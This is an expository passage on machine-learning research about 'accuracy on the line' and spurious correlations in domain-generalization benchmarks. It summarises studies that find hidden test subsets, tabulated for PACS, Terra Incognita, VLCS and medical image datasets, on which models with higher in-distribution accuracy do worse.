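Models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually also more accurate on a new domain. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line", because plotting the two accuracies for many models gives roughly a straight line. It suggests that better ordinary training will also improve results in new domains. Some researchers have taken it as a sign that models rarely rely on misleading clues, because a model that made better use of such clues should gain accuracy on familiar data and lose it elsewhere.

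Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found that averaging over a whole test set can hide this effect (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, 2025). They trained hundreds or thousands of networks on each dataset and recorded which test images each network classified correctly. They then searched for a large group of test images on which networks with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy. The search gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimize the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the weighted test images.

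The table shows the largest group they found in each test set with a correlation of about −0.3 or below.

| Test set | Number of images | Share in the group |
|---|---|---|
| PACS sketches | 3,929 | 6% |
| Terra Incognita, one camera location | 6,122 | 25% |
| VLCS, LabelMe photos | 2,656 | 30% |
| Slides from one hospital | 129,838 | 25% |
| Slides from another hospital | 146,722 | 40% |
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 75% |

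On this measure, the PACS test on sketches contains far fewer harmful clues than the medical and wildlife tests. The small size of PACS is unlikely to be the reason, because the VLCS test set is even smaller and has a much larger group of these clues. The number of classes may have some effect, since both medical tasks have only two.

The groups also seem to have more in common than difficulty. In Terra Incognita, they included partly hidden bobcats and infrared photos, and left out images such as those with a bobcat in the centre of the frame in daylight. On chest X-rays, models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. When Salaudeen and colleagues chose images only because most networks got them wrong, the correlation was close to zero, so wrong labels and hard images alone don't explain the result.

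A search through thousands of images will find some that fit the pattern by chance, so the researchers tested each group on networks they had not used to find it. The pattern holds for other networks, but the researchers did not test it on new images from the same hospital or camera. The shares are therefore better for comparing datasets than for estimating how often a deployed model would fail.

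These results, like Ye and colleagues' estimate that PACS has almost no correlation shift, help explain why a model that scores well on PACS may not perform well in a hospital. *Spawrious* (2023) similarly points out that DomainBed's datasets, apart from Colored MNIST, do not deliberately include spurious correlations. It says the same of the WILDS satellite dataset, so a dataset with a realistic shift does not necessarily test whether a model relies on spurious correlations.

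Specialised methods might have more of an advantage in tests with stronger spurious correlations. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to clinical data and reversed them in the test set. Domain generalization methods clearly beat ERM only when the correlation was so extreme that ERM relied on it completely and did worse than random guessing. Even then, these methods did much worse than ERM did on the original data.

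In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) set out the conditions a test must meet to reveal reliance on spurious features. Tests that meet these conditions don't show accuracy on the line, the strong correlation between a model's accuracy on familiar domains and on new ones. Most of the leading datasets the researchers examined still showed this correlation, which suggests that these datasets are poor tests of such reliance. For new datasets, they recommend looking for events, such as a pandemic, that change the link between a spurious feature and the label.
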